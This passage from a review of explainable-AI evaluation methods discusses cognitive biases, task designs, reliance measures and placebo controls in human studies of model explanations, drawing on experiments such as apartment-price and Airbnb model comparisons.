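Insensitivity to sample size is especially worrying because learning programs tend to produce narrow rules that look accurate on a few cases. Suppose one rule for spotting defaulters was right for 9 of the 10 past applicants it covered, and another was right for 800 of 1,000. The first rule's success rate is higher, at 90% against 80%, but with only ten cases its true rate could plausibly be between about 60% and 98%, while the second rule's is probably between 77% and 82%. A reader who sees only the percentages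 will tend to choose the first. Kliegr and colleagues recommend showing counts, such as "80 out of 100", because people make fewer errors with counts than with percentages.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

The illusion of explanatory depth is people's belief that they understand how something works better than they do. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) describes how Chromik and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to explanations of models. They found that users took explanations of single predictions as a guide to the whole model, and argued that simple local explanations lead people to overestimate their understanding. If so, asking people whether they understand a model will favour short explanations with gaps they don't notice.

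Xuan and colleagues studied what people do when they reach such a gap. They trained a neural network on six features from the FICO lending data and showed nine lay people three explanations of one applicant's score. A higher score meant a better chance of approval. The first explanation was a SHAP feature attribution, the second listed the smallest changes that would raise the score to a target, and the third was a set of curves, each showing how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

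The participants answered questions about each explanation in turn, and rarely noticed when an explanation lacked the information needed to answer one. All nine used the curves to judge which features had mattered most, and one chose the feature with "the steepest curve". But a steep curve means the score would change a lot if the feature did, which is different from how much the feature contributed to the current score.

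Four of the nine also assumed that they could tell from an attribution whether increasing a feature would improve the score. Suppose the score is highest for people with five open accounts and lower for people with fewer or more. Applicants with two accounts and with nine could both get a negative attribution for this feature, but the first would improve their score by opening accounts and the second by closing some.

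Seeing all three explanations side by side didn't reliably correct these mistakes. Some participants found a second explanation that seemed to agree with their conclusion and took this as confirmation that they had read the first correctly. This is a form of confirmation bias, and adding more charts to a screen could make it worse.

Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online, using either attributions or curves. Each person answered ten questions about two new applicants. The right answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who received no extra help chose it only 28.7% of the time with attributions and 16.4% with curves. They did much better on questions the explanation did cover, getting 67.6% right with attributions.

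Other participants first practised with a chat system that pointed out when a question went beyond the explanation and then offered another explanation that covered it. Afterwards, without the system, they recognized 65.7% of unanswerable questions for attributions and 60.6% for curves. Some may have learned only to choose "cannot tell" more often, but participants also did better on the answerable questions, so the practice must have taught them something more.

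Another group practised with a version that pointed out the limits without further explanation. With attributions, they recognized about half of the unanswerable questions, 21 points more than people without help, but rated the attribution as significantly less detailed. Ratings of the curves didn't show the same drop. The result for attributions shows that a warning can improve understanding and still lower ratings, which would give a designer who relied on ratings a reason to remove it.

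### Trust in systems and texts that do nothing

People may also rate a system highly because of what they expect from it. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) had people solve word puzzles and told some of them that an AI was adjusting the difficulty to help, although no AI was running.

The first experiment analysed 255 people in three groups. People who believed that the AI was responding to their errors expected to do better than people who believed they had no help, and afterwards thought they had done better. A story about an AI that read stress from people's webcams had no significant effect. The groups did not differ significantly in how many puzzles they solved.

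In the second experiment, 75 people tried the puzzles with and without the webcam story. When they thought the AI was helping, they expected to solve about three more puzzles out of 40 and rated their performance higher afterwards. They solved 61.2% of the puzzles with the supposed AI and 60.8% without it.

These experiments show that an impressive description can raise ratings. When participants in a study know which explanation method is new, some of its advantage may come from that knowledge. The experiments don't show that an empty explanation earns trust, because they involved no explanations of a model.

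*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether well-written explanations help their readers. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote short explanations based on SHAP attributions from a model that forecasts a household's electricity use. The same two language models were the readers in all five experiments, and there were no human participants.

The text didn't significantly improve the readers' accuracy on any of the five tasks. When they estimated the size of a forecast's error, they were right 41.7% of the time without the text and 39.2% with it. In another task, the researchers made some forecasts unreliable by altering their inputs. The readers flagged 30% of these forecasts without the text but only 15% with it, apparently because the text made odd inputs sound reasonable.

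One experiment included a placebo explanation, which was text about a different forecast. The readers' average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 without text, 3.95 with the right text and 3.90 with the wrong text. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence regardless of its content. Their evidence is thin, since the rise with the wrong text was small and narrowly missed statistical significance.

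The results give developers reason to be wary of letting language models grade explanations, but people may react differently. However, Lukassen and colleagues cite Shymanski and colleagues (2025), who found that human users were as satisfied with placebo explanations as with ones they could act on.

### What expertise changes

Researchers can balance a bias through their choice of participants only if the bias varies enough between people, and some biases do not. Kliegr and colleagues report that the conjunction fallacy appears in children, university students, experts and people with statistical training. Teaching people logic makes the fallacy less common but does not remove it. In an experiment by Charness and colleagues (2010), paying for correct answers cut the error rate from 58% to 33%. Even psychologists who know statistics neglect sample size. Replacing lay participants with loan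 officers would therefore probably not remove either bias.

The recognition heuristic depends more on the reader. A loan officer knows what "revolving credit" means and many applicants don't, so the two groups may prefer different rules, which a study could test by including both. But even experts meet unfamiliar features in large datasets, and Kliegr and colleagues suggest that they may then favour the features they recognize.

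It is less clear whether expertise stops people from reading too much into explanations. Xuan and colleagues, whose online participants mostly knew little about AI, call for tests with experts. But they also cite Kaur and colleagues (2020), who found that data scientists often misused interpretability tools. Experts may still fill gaps in an explanation, but with different assumptions from those novices make. Kosch and colleagues also recruited from the general public, so it remains open whether people who build AI systems would be less impressed by a description of one.

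Belief bias is widespread, but the beliefs behind it vary from reader to reader. If some participants think that a long credit history lowers risk and others think it doesn't matter, their preferences can partly cancel out in a mixed sample. This doesn't happen when participants share the same beliefs. Lakkaraju and Bastani's students agreed so strongly about race and gender that recruiting more of them would have produced the same misplaced trust. To avoid this, researchers would have to recruit people with different views or, as González and colleagues did, include a model that behaves in ways nobody expects.

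## What participants are asked to do, and what each task measures

The biases that matter in a study depend partly on what participants have to do. Researchers mostly use five tasks: rating an explanation, predicting the model's output (forward simulation), predicting how the output changes when an input changes, spotting the model's errors, and making a decision with the model's help.

### Three scores for one apartment

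Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, gave people a model that predicts New York apartment prices. Prices make it easy to see what the common scores measure. Let $m$ be the model's prediction and $g$ a person's guess of that prediction. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the person's own estimates of the price before and after seeing $m$.

$$\text{simulation error} = |g - m| \qquad \text{deviation} = |u_2 - m| \qquad \text{weight of advice} = \frac{u_2 - u_1}{m - u_1}$$

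Suppose the model predicts 1,000,000 dollars and a participant guesses that it will predict 900,000. Her own estimate is 800,000 before she sees the prediction and 950,000 afterwards. Her simulation error is 100,000 dollars and her deviation is 50,000. Her weight of advice is 150,000 / 200,000 = 0.75, because she moved three quarters of the way towards the model's prediction.

Suppose the apartment sold for 850,000 dollars, so her first estimate was 50,000 too low and her second was 100,000 too high. If an explanation had persuaded her to follow the model even more closely, her deviation would have fallen and her weight of advice would have risen, without any improvement in her understanding or her estimate. Both scores measure reliance, so anything that makes a model look impressive can change them.

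Deviation is also small for people whose own estimate was already close to the model's. Weight of advice corrects for this by using the estimate people give before seeing the model's, although committing to an estimate first may change how they treat the advice.

### Ratings, predictions and changed inputs

Ratings are quick to collect, but they can rise because an explanation is agreeable, familiar or well written. Counterfactual explanations give a change to the input that would have altered the output. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports that people consistently say these explanations help them understand the model, but that several studies that tested their understanding could not confirm it. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, also criticize studies that ask which explanation is "better" without specifying what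 the explanation is for.

Forward simulation asks participants to predict the model's output. Their predictions can be checked, so an agreeable explanation isn't enough for a good score. Belief bias can still raise the score, as González and colleagues showed, and so can an explanation that gives the answer away. Researchers therefore usually hide the model's output, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) did during its test. But a participant who knows the model's average prediction can still add the SHAP attributions to it and get the answer without learning how the model would treat another input.

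Researchers also have to decide which output counts as correct. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) notes that a participant's guess can match either the model or the surrogate that explains it. Someone who reads the eight-leaf tree from the lending example perfectly will match the tree every time, but the black box only 90% of the time. Scoring people against the tree would measure how well they read trees, and a surrogate's poor fidelity would not lower their scores.

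Changing the input makes the test harder. Participants may see one case with its output and predict the output for an altered version, or they may have to find a change that flips the output. Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested 340 people on the second version and on forward simulation. The models classified wines by quality or mushrooms as edible or not, and the explanations were a set of weights, a decision tree or both. People did worse at flipping the output than at predicting it. Weights helped most with the wines, and trees helped most with the mushrooms, where the relationships were less linear.

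Prior knowledge can raise scores on changed inputs too. Most people know that extra floor space makes an apartment more expensive, so they can often predict the direction of a change without any explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) deals with this by having a predictor answer twice, first without the explanation and then with it:

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without explanation}$$

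The task measures only the improvement over what the predictor could work out without the explanation. With human participants, though, some of that improvement could come from having longer to think.

### Spotting the model's errors

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) used 19 studies, with 50 people each, to test four ways of explaining image classifiers. Many of the studies used photos of birds without species names, so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about birds. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right.

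With heatmaps from GradCAM, one of the four methods, people believed 72.4% of the correct bird predictions, but also 67.2% of the wrong ones. A study that used only correct predictions would have made the heatmaps look helpful, even though someone who believed every prediction would have scored 100% on it. On an equal mix of correct and wrong predictions, these participants would have been right about 53% of the time. Kim and colleagues attribute the belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias. Participants who were generally suspicious would score higher on wrong predictions and lower on correct ones, so a study needs both kinds of prediction.

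In another task, people saw heatmaps for four possible species. They chose the species they thought was correct and the species they thought the model had predicted. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| With GradCAM heatmaps, participants identified | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The correct species | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| The model's prediction | 69.2% | 53.6% |

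When the model was wrong, people identified its prediction about twice as often as they would have by guessing, but they were no better than chance at identifying the correct species. The same heatmaps would look fairly good in a forward simulation study and useless in a study of error correction. But identifying the correct species is a demanding test, because a person can notice that a model is wrong without knowing the right answer.

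Across the studies, participants said they would choose a model without explanations only if it were, on average, 6.2% more accurate than one with explanations for a low-risk use, and 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk use. These are only stated preferences, but they suggest that people would give up accuracy for explanations even though the explanations do little to help them catch errors.

### Making a decision with the model's help

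In the task closest to real use, people make decisions with a model's help, and researchers measure how accurate those decisions are. If the model is more accurate than the person, copying it more often will raise the person's accuracy.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this problem in earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. In one study, people trying to recognize fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model and its explanations, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. A person could match the 74.6% by accepting the model's answer on a random 65% or so of the reviews and judging the rest alone.

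Bansal and colleagues used models that were about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. Most participants saw the model's answer and its confidence, and some of them also saw an explanation, either highlighted text or a short written argument.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model was right 84% of the time. People who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding an explanation gave 88%, which is not a significant difference, and explanations didn't significantly help on the other two tasks either.

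This average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, it made them more accurate when the model was wrong, possibly because people could easily see most of the model's mistakes there.

Newer studies show a similar pattern. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, even though their confidence had risen. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on the AI, but much of the increase was in cases where the AI was wrong. Accuracy didn't meaningfully change.

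*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles. People were 0.52 standard deviations more accurate with an AI's answer and an explanation than with no help. Adding the explanation to the AI's answer improved accuracy by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). In Bansal and colleagues' beer study, where accuracy had a standard deviation of about 5 points, a gain of 0.09 standard deviations would be less than half a point.

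Even that estimate may be too high. The gain was 0.28 in studies that Haag rated as having a high risk of bias from flaws in design or reporting, but 0.05, and not statistically significant, in those rated low-risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Haag left out studies that asked people to predict the model's output, so a small effect on decisions doesn't mean that people learned nothing about the model.

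### The same explanations in two tasks

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, tested whether results from forward simulation carry over to decisions. They showed people 24 photos of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanation was either four similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognized.

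In the first experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation and both kinds of explanation, one kind after the other.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: share who preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
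| Deciding for themselves: share who preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |
| Deciding for themselves: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The forward simulation scores did not reveal the 15-point difference in how well people handled the AI's errors. Preferences reversed between the tasks, and the people making decisions preferred the explanation that helped them less when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

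They think this is because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but can make a decision while barely looking at it. In a further study, 11 people made the same decisions while saying their thoughts aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in forward simulation. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. The sample is too small to be sure, but asking participants to think aloud, a standard way of observing them, may change which explanation they prefer.

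The experiments show that a designer can't assume forward simulation will predict how well people make decisions. But they compared only two explanations on one subject, so they don't show that forward simulation is always misleading.

### Measuring what people do with an explanation

An explanation may be useful without making a decision more accurate. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026), Mansi, Kim and Riedl interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imaginary systems that recommended drug doses or computer science courses. From the interviews, they listed 60 actions that people would take in response to 12 kinds of information. Some were visible, such as consulting a colleague, but most of the actions that came up in the interviews were changes in thinking, such as recognizing another option. A study that records only decisions could miss these changes.

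Mansi and colleagues suggest that designers state which action each piece of information should lead to, and then check whether users take it. For example, designers of a tool for child welfare workers might expect a risk score to change which cases workers investigate, but find that workers mainly want to discuss the case with colleagues. Stating the action in advance gives designers a specific expectation that a study can prove wrong. However, users can act on an explanation that is inaccurate, as when a bank gives a loan applicant a false reason for refusal and she pays off debts because of it.

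*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations made people's decisions fairer. The 48 participants made parole decisions alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. For each person, the researchers calculated the gap between accuracy for Black and white candidates, regardless of which was higher. The last row of the table, which is not from the study, gives the average gap expected by chance from people who have no bias and are right 60% of the time.

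| | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Usability rating (out of 100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |
| Average gap between groups | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap expected by chance | about 27 points | about 19 points | about 14 points |

In the study by Daish and colleagues, people working alone judged only four candidates from each group, so a single mistake changed their accuracy for that group by 25 percentage points. The accuracy gap between groups would have shrunk as the number of decisions grew, even if nobody's behaviour had changed. The researchers conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, and report that they found no significant effect of the unequal numbers of decisions in a simulation they ran beforehand. But the chance figures suggest that those unequal numbers could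 account for the whole improvement.

The charts were also placebo explanations, because the researchers generated them at random instead of from a model. Any real effect would have come from drawing attention to bias, not from teaching people about the AI. Agreement with the AI did not change significantly, and people found the system harder to use with the charts.

### Choosing a task for a stated use

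Liao and colleagues argue that researchers should choose their tests according to what an explanation is for. An engineer looking for faults may need high fidelity, while a lay person using an AI for advice may accept a less faithful explanation if it is shorter. If an explanation is meant to warn users when a prediction is unreliable, they suggest testing whether people can tell from it that the model is uncertain. Forward simulation doesn't measure this, because a person can correctly predict a model's answer without knowing whether to believe it.

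In the lending example, a refused applicant wants to know what to change, while a loan officer has to catch bad recommendations. An explanation could score well on a test of one use and badly on a test of the other, so an average of the two scores wouldn't help either person much.

Paying participants is often one of the smaller obstacles to running a study. Kim and colleagues spent only 70 dollars on one study with 50 online workers, and say that the main obstacles are the time and expertise needed to design the tasks and the interface. Harder tasks also exclude people. Of the 508 workers Bansal and colleagues recruited for the law questions, only 35% passed the screening and finished. Professionals are harder to recruit and have less time, and the interviews with doctors and teachers lasted 72 minutes on average. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that requiring realistic tasks for every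 new method could slow research.

A test designed for one use also supports narrower conclusions. If loan officers catch more errors with a certain explanation, that doesn't show that applicants would understand it, or that doctors would catch more errors with the same kind of explanation. Even with the same tasks and the same kinds of explanation, Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that a different kind did best when they switched from wines to mushrooms.

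## Study designs that isolate the effect of an explanation

People who see explanations can score higher than people who don't, for reasons unrelated to the explanations' content. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people judged charts that explained a model's output, with or without added text from a language model. They rated their understanding at 3.96 out of 5 with the text and 3.61 without it, and their trust at 4.01 and 3.76. Comparing text with no text can't show whether people learned something from the text or felt better informed just because there was text to read.

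### What each control rules out

A group that gets no explanations shows how well participants can do the task without them. Buçinca and colleagues used two such groups in their study of meals, which let them separate the benefit of the AI's advice from the benefit of explaining it. One group worked without the AI, and the other saw its recommendations without explanations.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), 1,150 participants studied examples of an image classifier's decisions, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its decisions on new images. Nobody saw heatmaps during the test, so a heatmap couldn't reveal the answer. The study's score compares the predictions of participants who had studied with heatmaps to those of participants who hadn't.

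$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy after studying with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after studying without them}}$$

A utility of 1 means that the explanations added nothing.

Giving the comparison group a placebo explanation controls for the possibility that people do better only because they take longer to think. As a placebo, Colin and colleagues used heatmaps of what stands out visually in a photo, computed without the model. These scored 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94 in three tasks, where 1.00 means no benefit, so merely having a heatmap didn't help. GradCAM heatmaps scored 1.34 for a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, probably because of what they revealed about the model. On a set of photos, half of which the model had misclassified, no method scored above 1.00. Computed fidelity scores didn't predict which methods would help people.

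*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared real explanations with both placebos and no explanation. In the study, 189 people chose the best age for various imaginary Americans to start claiming a Social Security pension. During practice, one group read real explanations, such as "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later". Another read placebos, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". A third read no explanations. In a later test without explanations, answers were wrong by an average of 2.52 years in the real-explanation group, 3.05 years in the placebo group and 2.87 years in the group given no explanations.

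Participants who read real explanations did significantly better than those who read placebos, but their lead over participants who read no explanation narrowly missed statistical significance. The placebo comparison was more favorable because people who read placebos did slightly worse than people who read nothing. Including both control groups keeps researchers from reporting only the more favorable comparison. Participants were equally satisfied with the AI whether its explanations were real or placebos, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the difference in learning.

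Placebo groups are uncommon. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) found that most studies compared explanations with no explanation, and discussed placebos as a possible replacement for that baseline.

An explanation can also give one group facts that the other group lacks. Lukassen and colleagues, whose readers were language models, controlled for this in one experiment. They gave both groups the SHAP values and the model's error figures, but gave only one group the text describing them.

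Differences in presentation can also distort a comparison. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), an earlier study by the Social Security team, taught people chess tactics. The rest of the screen blurred for a moment whenever the AI gave an explanation, so people without explanations could play with fewer interruptions, and speed counted towards the score. The researchers suspect that the interruptions annoyed the other two groups and hid some of the benefit of explanations. Giving every group the same layout, colours and delays avoids the problem. Every group should also hear the same description of the system, since Kosch and colleagues changed people's expectations with a description alone.

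If participants always see the explained cases second, they may do better because they have had more practice, or worse because they are tired. Researchers can put the cases in random order or, as Colin and colleagues did, use different people for each condition.

Researchers who preregister a study record their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect data. This rules out another possible reason for a positive result, which is that the researchers made many comparisons and found one that passed by chance. If a study makes 20 independent comparisons and none of the effects is real, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% threshold. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) reports a preregistered study in which lay people judged an AI's classifications of skin lesions. The study also paid a bonus for accurately estimating the quality of predictions, which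 gave participants a reason to be careful without rewarding high or low trust.

Finally, a team that keeps adjusting an explanation until its participants do well may have overfitted it to those participants. Herman fears the same problem across a whole field. The final test therefore needs people who took no part in the tuning, just as machine learning models are tested on data that wasn't used to tune them.

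### Four experiments with the same predictions

Comparing a readable model with a black box is especially difficult because the two usually make different predictions. If people do better with one, it may simply be the better model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2018 and in its final form in 2021, removed this difference in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. Their simpler model priced New York apartments with two features:

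$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

A second model used the same three numbers and also adjusted for six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The researchers rounded all predictions to the nearest $100,000 and chose ordinary apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions were equal. Each participant saw one of the models, either with its coefficients (the numbers in the formula) or as a black box. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment.

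The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group that saw no model. After ten practice apartments, participants saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The table gives averages for the first ten new apartments, in thousands of dollars.

| | Two features, visible | Eight features, visible | Two features, hidden | Eight features, hidden | No model |
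|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation error | 132 | 261 | 206 | 239 | – |
| Deviation from the model | 155 | 164 | 144 | 151 | – |
| Error in estimating the real price | 233 | 248 | 232 | 234 | 331 |

As the researchers expected, showing the coefficients made the two-feature model much easier to predict. They also expected people to follow this model more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients, but the difference (155 versus 151) was not significant. Having a model improved people's estimates by about $100,000, and its presentation made little difference. Their estimates would have improved further if they had copied the model's predictions.

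The study deliberately included two apartments that the models overpriced, and always showed them last because people trust a model less after they see it make a mistake. The models valued each bathroom at $350,000, so they priced small apartments with many bathrooms too high. The first was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that had sold for $649,000, which the two-feature model priced at $1.19 million. The second was an invented 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which both models priced at $1.5 million.

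The researchers expected visible coefficients to help people notice the problem, but they preregistered only that the groups would differ. People who saw the coefficients instead stayed significantly closer to the inflated price of the invented apartment. For the real apartment, people with a model made larger errors than people without one, and seeing the coefficients made those errors larger still. The researchers had found the traps by reading the coefficients, so visible coefficients can evidently help someone who is looking for a fault, but they can also distract someone who is pricing one apartment after another.

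The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people to test the unexpected result. They divided prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. This time they predicted that visible coefficients would make people worse at correcting the models. The prediction held for the invented apartment, but the effect on how closely people followed the model for the real one was not significant. The researchers also replicated the earlier results for simulation and deviation.

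In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients reported more confidence in the model's predictions than people who saw the eight-feature model without its coefficients. The difference was statistically significant, at 0.25 points on a five-point scale. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison, and in the second experiment the difference was much smaller and not significant.

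### Measuring reliance without disturbing it

The third experiment, with 1,000 new people, used weight of advice to measure how far the model's prediction moved people from their own first estimate. In a pilot that did this one apartment at a time, people who could see the two-feature model's coefficients gave first estimates close to its predictions before seeing them, probably because they had learned the formula from earlier apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore collected all twelve first estimates before mentioning any model.

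Participants' reliance again did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. Labeling the hidden model's predictions "Human Expert" for another group made no significant difference either.

The two models in the main comparison differ in both the number of features and the visibility of the coefficients, so an effect of one can hide an effect of the other. The statistics in the paper's appendix imply that this happened in the third experiment. People gave significantly more weight to models with visible coefficients but slightly less weight to two-feature models, so the effects partly cancelled out. In the first experiment, however, people who could see the coefficients stayed about $12,000 further from the model's predictions on ordinary apartments. Visible coefficients may therefore affect how much people rely on a model, but the direction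 of the effect was not consistent.

The third experiment also failed to repeat the result for the traps. People who could see the models' coefficients corrected the inflated prices about as well as people who could not. Either the earlier result was a fluke or something in the procedure changed it.

### Testing information overload

The researchers suspected two causes. The first was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. People who knew the two-feature formula had guessed high, while people with a hidden model had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout. In the third experiment, the screen instead showed the participant's own earlier estimate of the price.

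The second suspected cause was information overload. A screen full of coefficients may keep people from noticing that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms. In the third experiment, people looked at each apartment before any coefficients appeared, so they had a better chance to notice.

The fourth experiment used 800 new participants and only the two-feature model. The researchers no longer asked people to guess the model's prediction, so that guess could not act as an anchor. Half the participants saw the coefficients. Independently, half saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and that they should take this into account. The trick cases were the invented apartment used earlier and an even stranger one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

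Without the message, people who saw the coefficients again stayed significantly closer to the inflated prices of both apartments, so the effect doesn't require people to anchor on a guess of the model's prediction. With the message, people moved further from the model, and seeing the coefficients no longer made a significant difference. This is consistent with the coefficients having kept people from noticing the layout, since the message draws attention to it.

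The evidence for overload is still indirect, because nobody measured what participants looked at or how burdened they felt. Visible coefficients might instead have made the price seem justified, and the message might have made people feel free to disagree. The gap between a significant difference and a nonsignificant one may also be due to chance. A rough calculation from the reported statistics suggests that the message did shrink the effect of visibility for the first apartment, but leaves this uncertain for the second.

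Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that designers warn users about unusual cases, ask for their own estimate first, and hide the coefficients until users want to see them. In the lending example, a loan officer would form a view of the application before opening the model's scoring table. The experiments didn't test these three measures together. The team has published the code and data for all its figures and statistical tests.

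### When random explanations look useful

None of the four experiments included a placebo explanation. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) used one in a study of 796 people on a similar subject, the nightly price of Airbnb listings.

Each participant made ten choices between two models. For each choice, they saw what both models had predicted for one past listing and how far off each prediction was. They also saw a bar chart for each model showing the features it relied on most. Then they picked the model they thought would be more accurate on new listings.

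The researchers trained one model on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles, and tested both on New York. The New York model was more accurate there and was always the right answer. The researchers randomized its position on the screen so that people couldn't score well by always choosing the same side.

Each person saw only one of four kinds of bar chart. The first used SHAP to explain a black-box model. The second and third showed the weights of linear models, one fitted with ridge regression, which keeps all weights small, and the other with lasso regression, which also sets some of them to zero. The fourth showed random numbers. All the charts had the same visual style, so no method could do better just because its chart was more attractive.

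Half the participants saw models trained on "dense" data, with 19 numerical features such as the number of beds. The others saw models trained on "sparse" data, which added eight features, mostly categories such as room type, which become columns of zeros and ones.

| Share of correct choices | Dense data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random bars (placebo) | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
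| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Random bars contain no information about which model is better, so people who relied on them should have been right about half the time. They were on the dense data, but on the sparse data they were right 60.2% of the time, more often than people who saw the real weights of a ridge or lasso model.

Dinu and colleagues conjecture that the placebo group, whose charts were useless, chose the model with the smaller error on the displayed listing, although the instructions warned against this. That strategy would give the right answer for five of the ten dense listings (50%) and six of the ten sparse ones (60%). These figures are very close to the group's actual accuracy, but the researchers call the idea speculative and say it needs its own experiment. Such an experiment could hide the displayed errors and see whether the placebo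 group's accuracy falls back to 50%.

Without the placebo group, a reader would have compared each score with guessing. SHAP's 69.5% on sparse data would have looked like a gain of 19.5 points, but it was only 9.3 points above the score for random bars. The lasso charts would have seemed slightly helpful, at 4.3 points above guessing, but they scored 5.9 points below random bars. If the conjecture is right, some real explanations drew people away from a more useful cue.

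Even the 9.3 points may overstate SHAP's effect, because the accuracy gap between the two models being compared varied with the type of chart. On the sparse data, the models behind the SHAP charts had accuracy scores of 0.65 and 0.29 on the New York test, against 0.61 and 0.46 for the ridge models. A larger gap may be easier to spot, so unless the placebo group judged the same pair as the SHAP group, some of SHAP's lead could come from an easier choice. On the dense data, the two ridge models differed by less than 0.01, so neither was much better than the other.

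### Separating people from questions

Percentages like these mix the effect of the charts with two other things: some people are better at the task, and some listings make the choice easier. Dinu and colleagues separated them with an item response model, a method that psychologists use to analyse tests. Each question is an "item", which here means a listing. The model estimates the probability that answer $i$ is correct:

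$$\Pr(y_i = 1) = \text{logit}^{-1}\big(\alpha_{\text{person}[i]} + \beta_{\text{item}[i]} + X_i\theta\big)$$

$\alpha$ is the person's ability, and $\beta$ is the item's easiness (its difficulty with the sign reversed). $X_i$ contains the other variables, such as the kind of chart, the number of features shown, and the person's education, and $\theta$ contains the size of each variable's effect. The function $\text{logit}^{-1}(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the sum into a probability.

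If all other effects are zero, a person of ability 0 has a 50% chance on an item of easiness 0 and a 73% chance on one of easiness 1. A person of ability 0.5 has an 82% chance on the easier item. The researchers fitted abilities, easiness values and effects together, which let them estimate a chart's effect while accounting for who saw it and on which listing.

By a cautious estimate, the listings' easiness varied with a standard deviation of at least 0.59. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance to 64%, a larger change than nearly all the other estimated effects would produce. There was no sign that the number of features shown mattered. The ridge charts did best overall after the model adjusted for the other factors, but they did worst on sparse data, where SHAP did best.

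When items differ this much, results from studies that use few of them are less reliable. Ten different listings might have produced a different ranking of the charts. If people did follow the displayed error, a single listing accounts for the whole difference between the placebo's 50% and 60%. The study would need more listings to fix this, because additional participants would all see the same ten.

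### What the controls leave out

Most of this evidence comes from lay people who did short tasks online. Participants in the apartment experiments saw at most 22 apartments and earned a flat fee of $1 to $2.50, however accurate they were. Those in Colin and colleagues' study finished in five to eight minutes. Such short studies can't show whether a loan officer who uses the same model every day would learn to ignore the coefficients that don't matter or stop reading the coefficients altogether.

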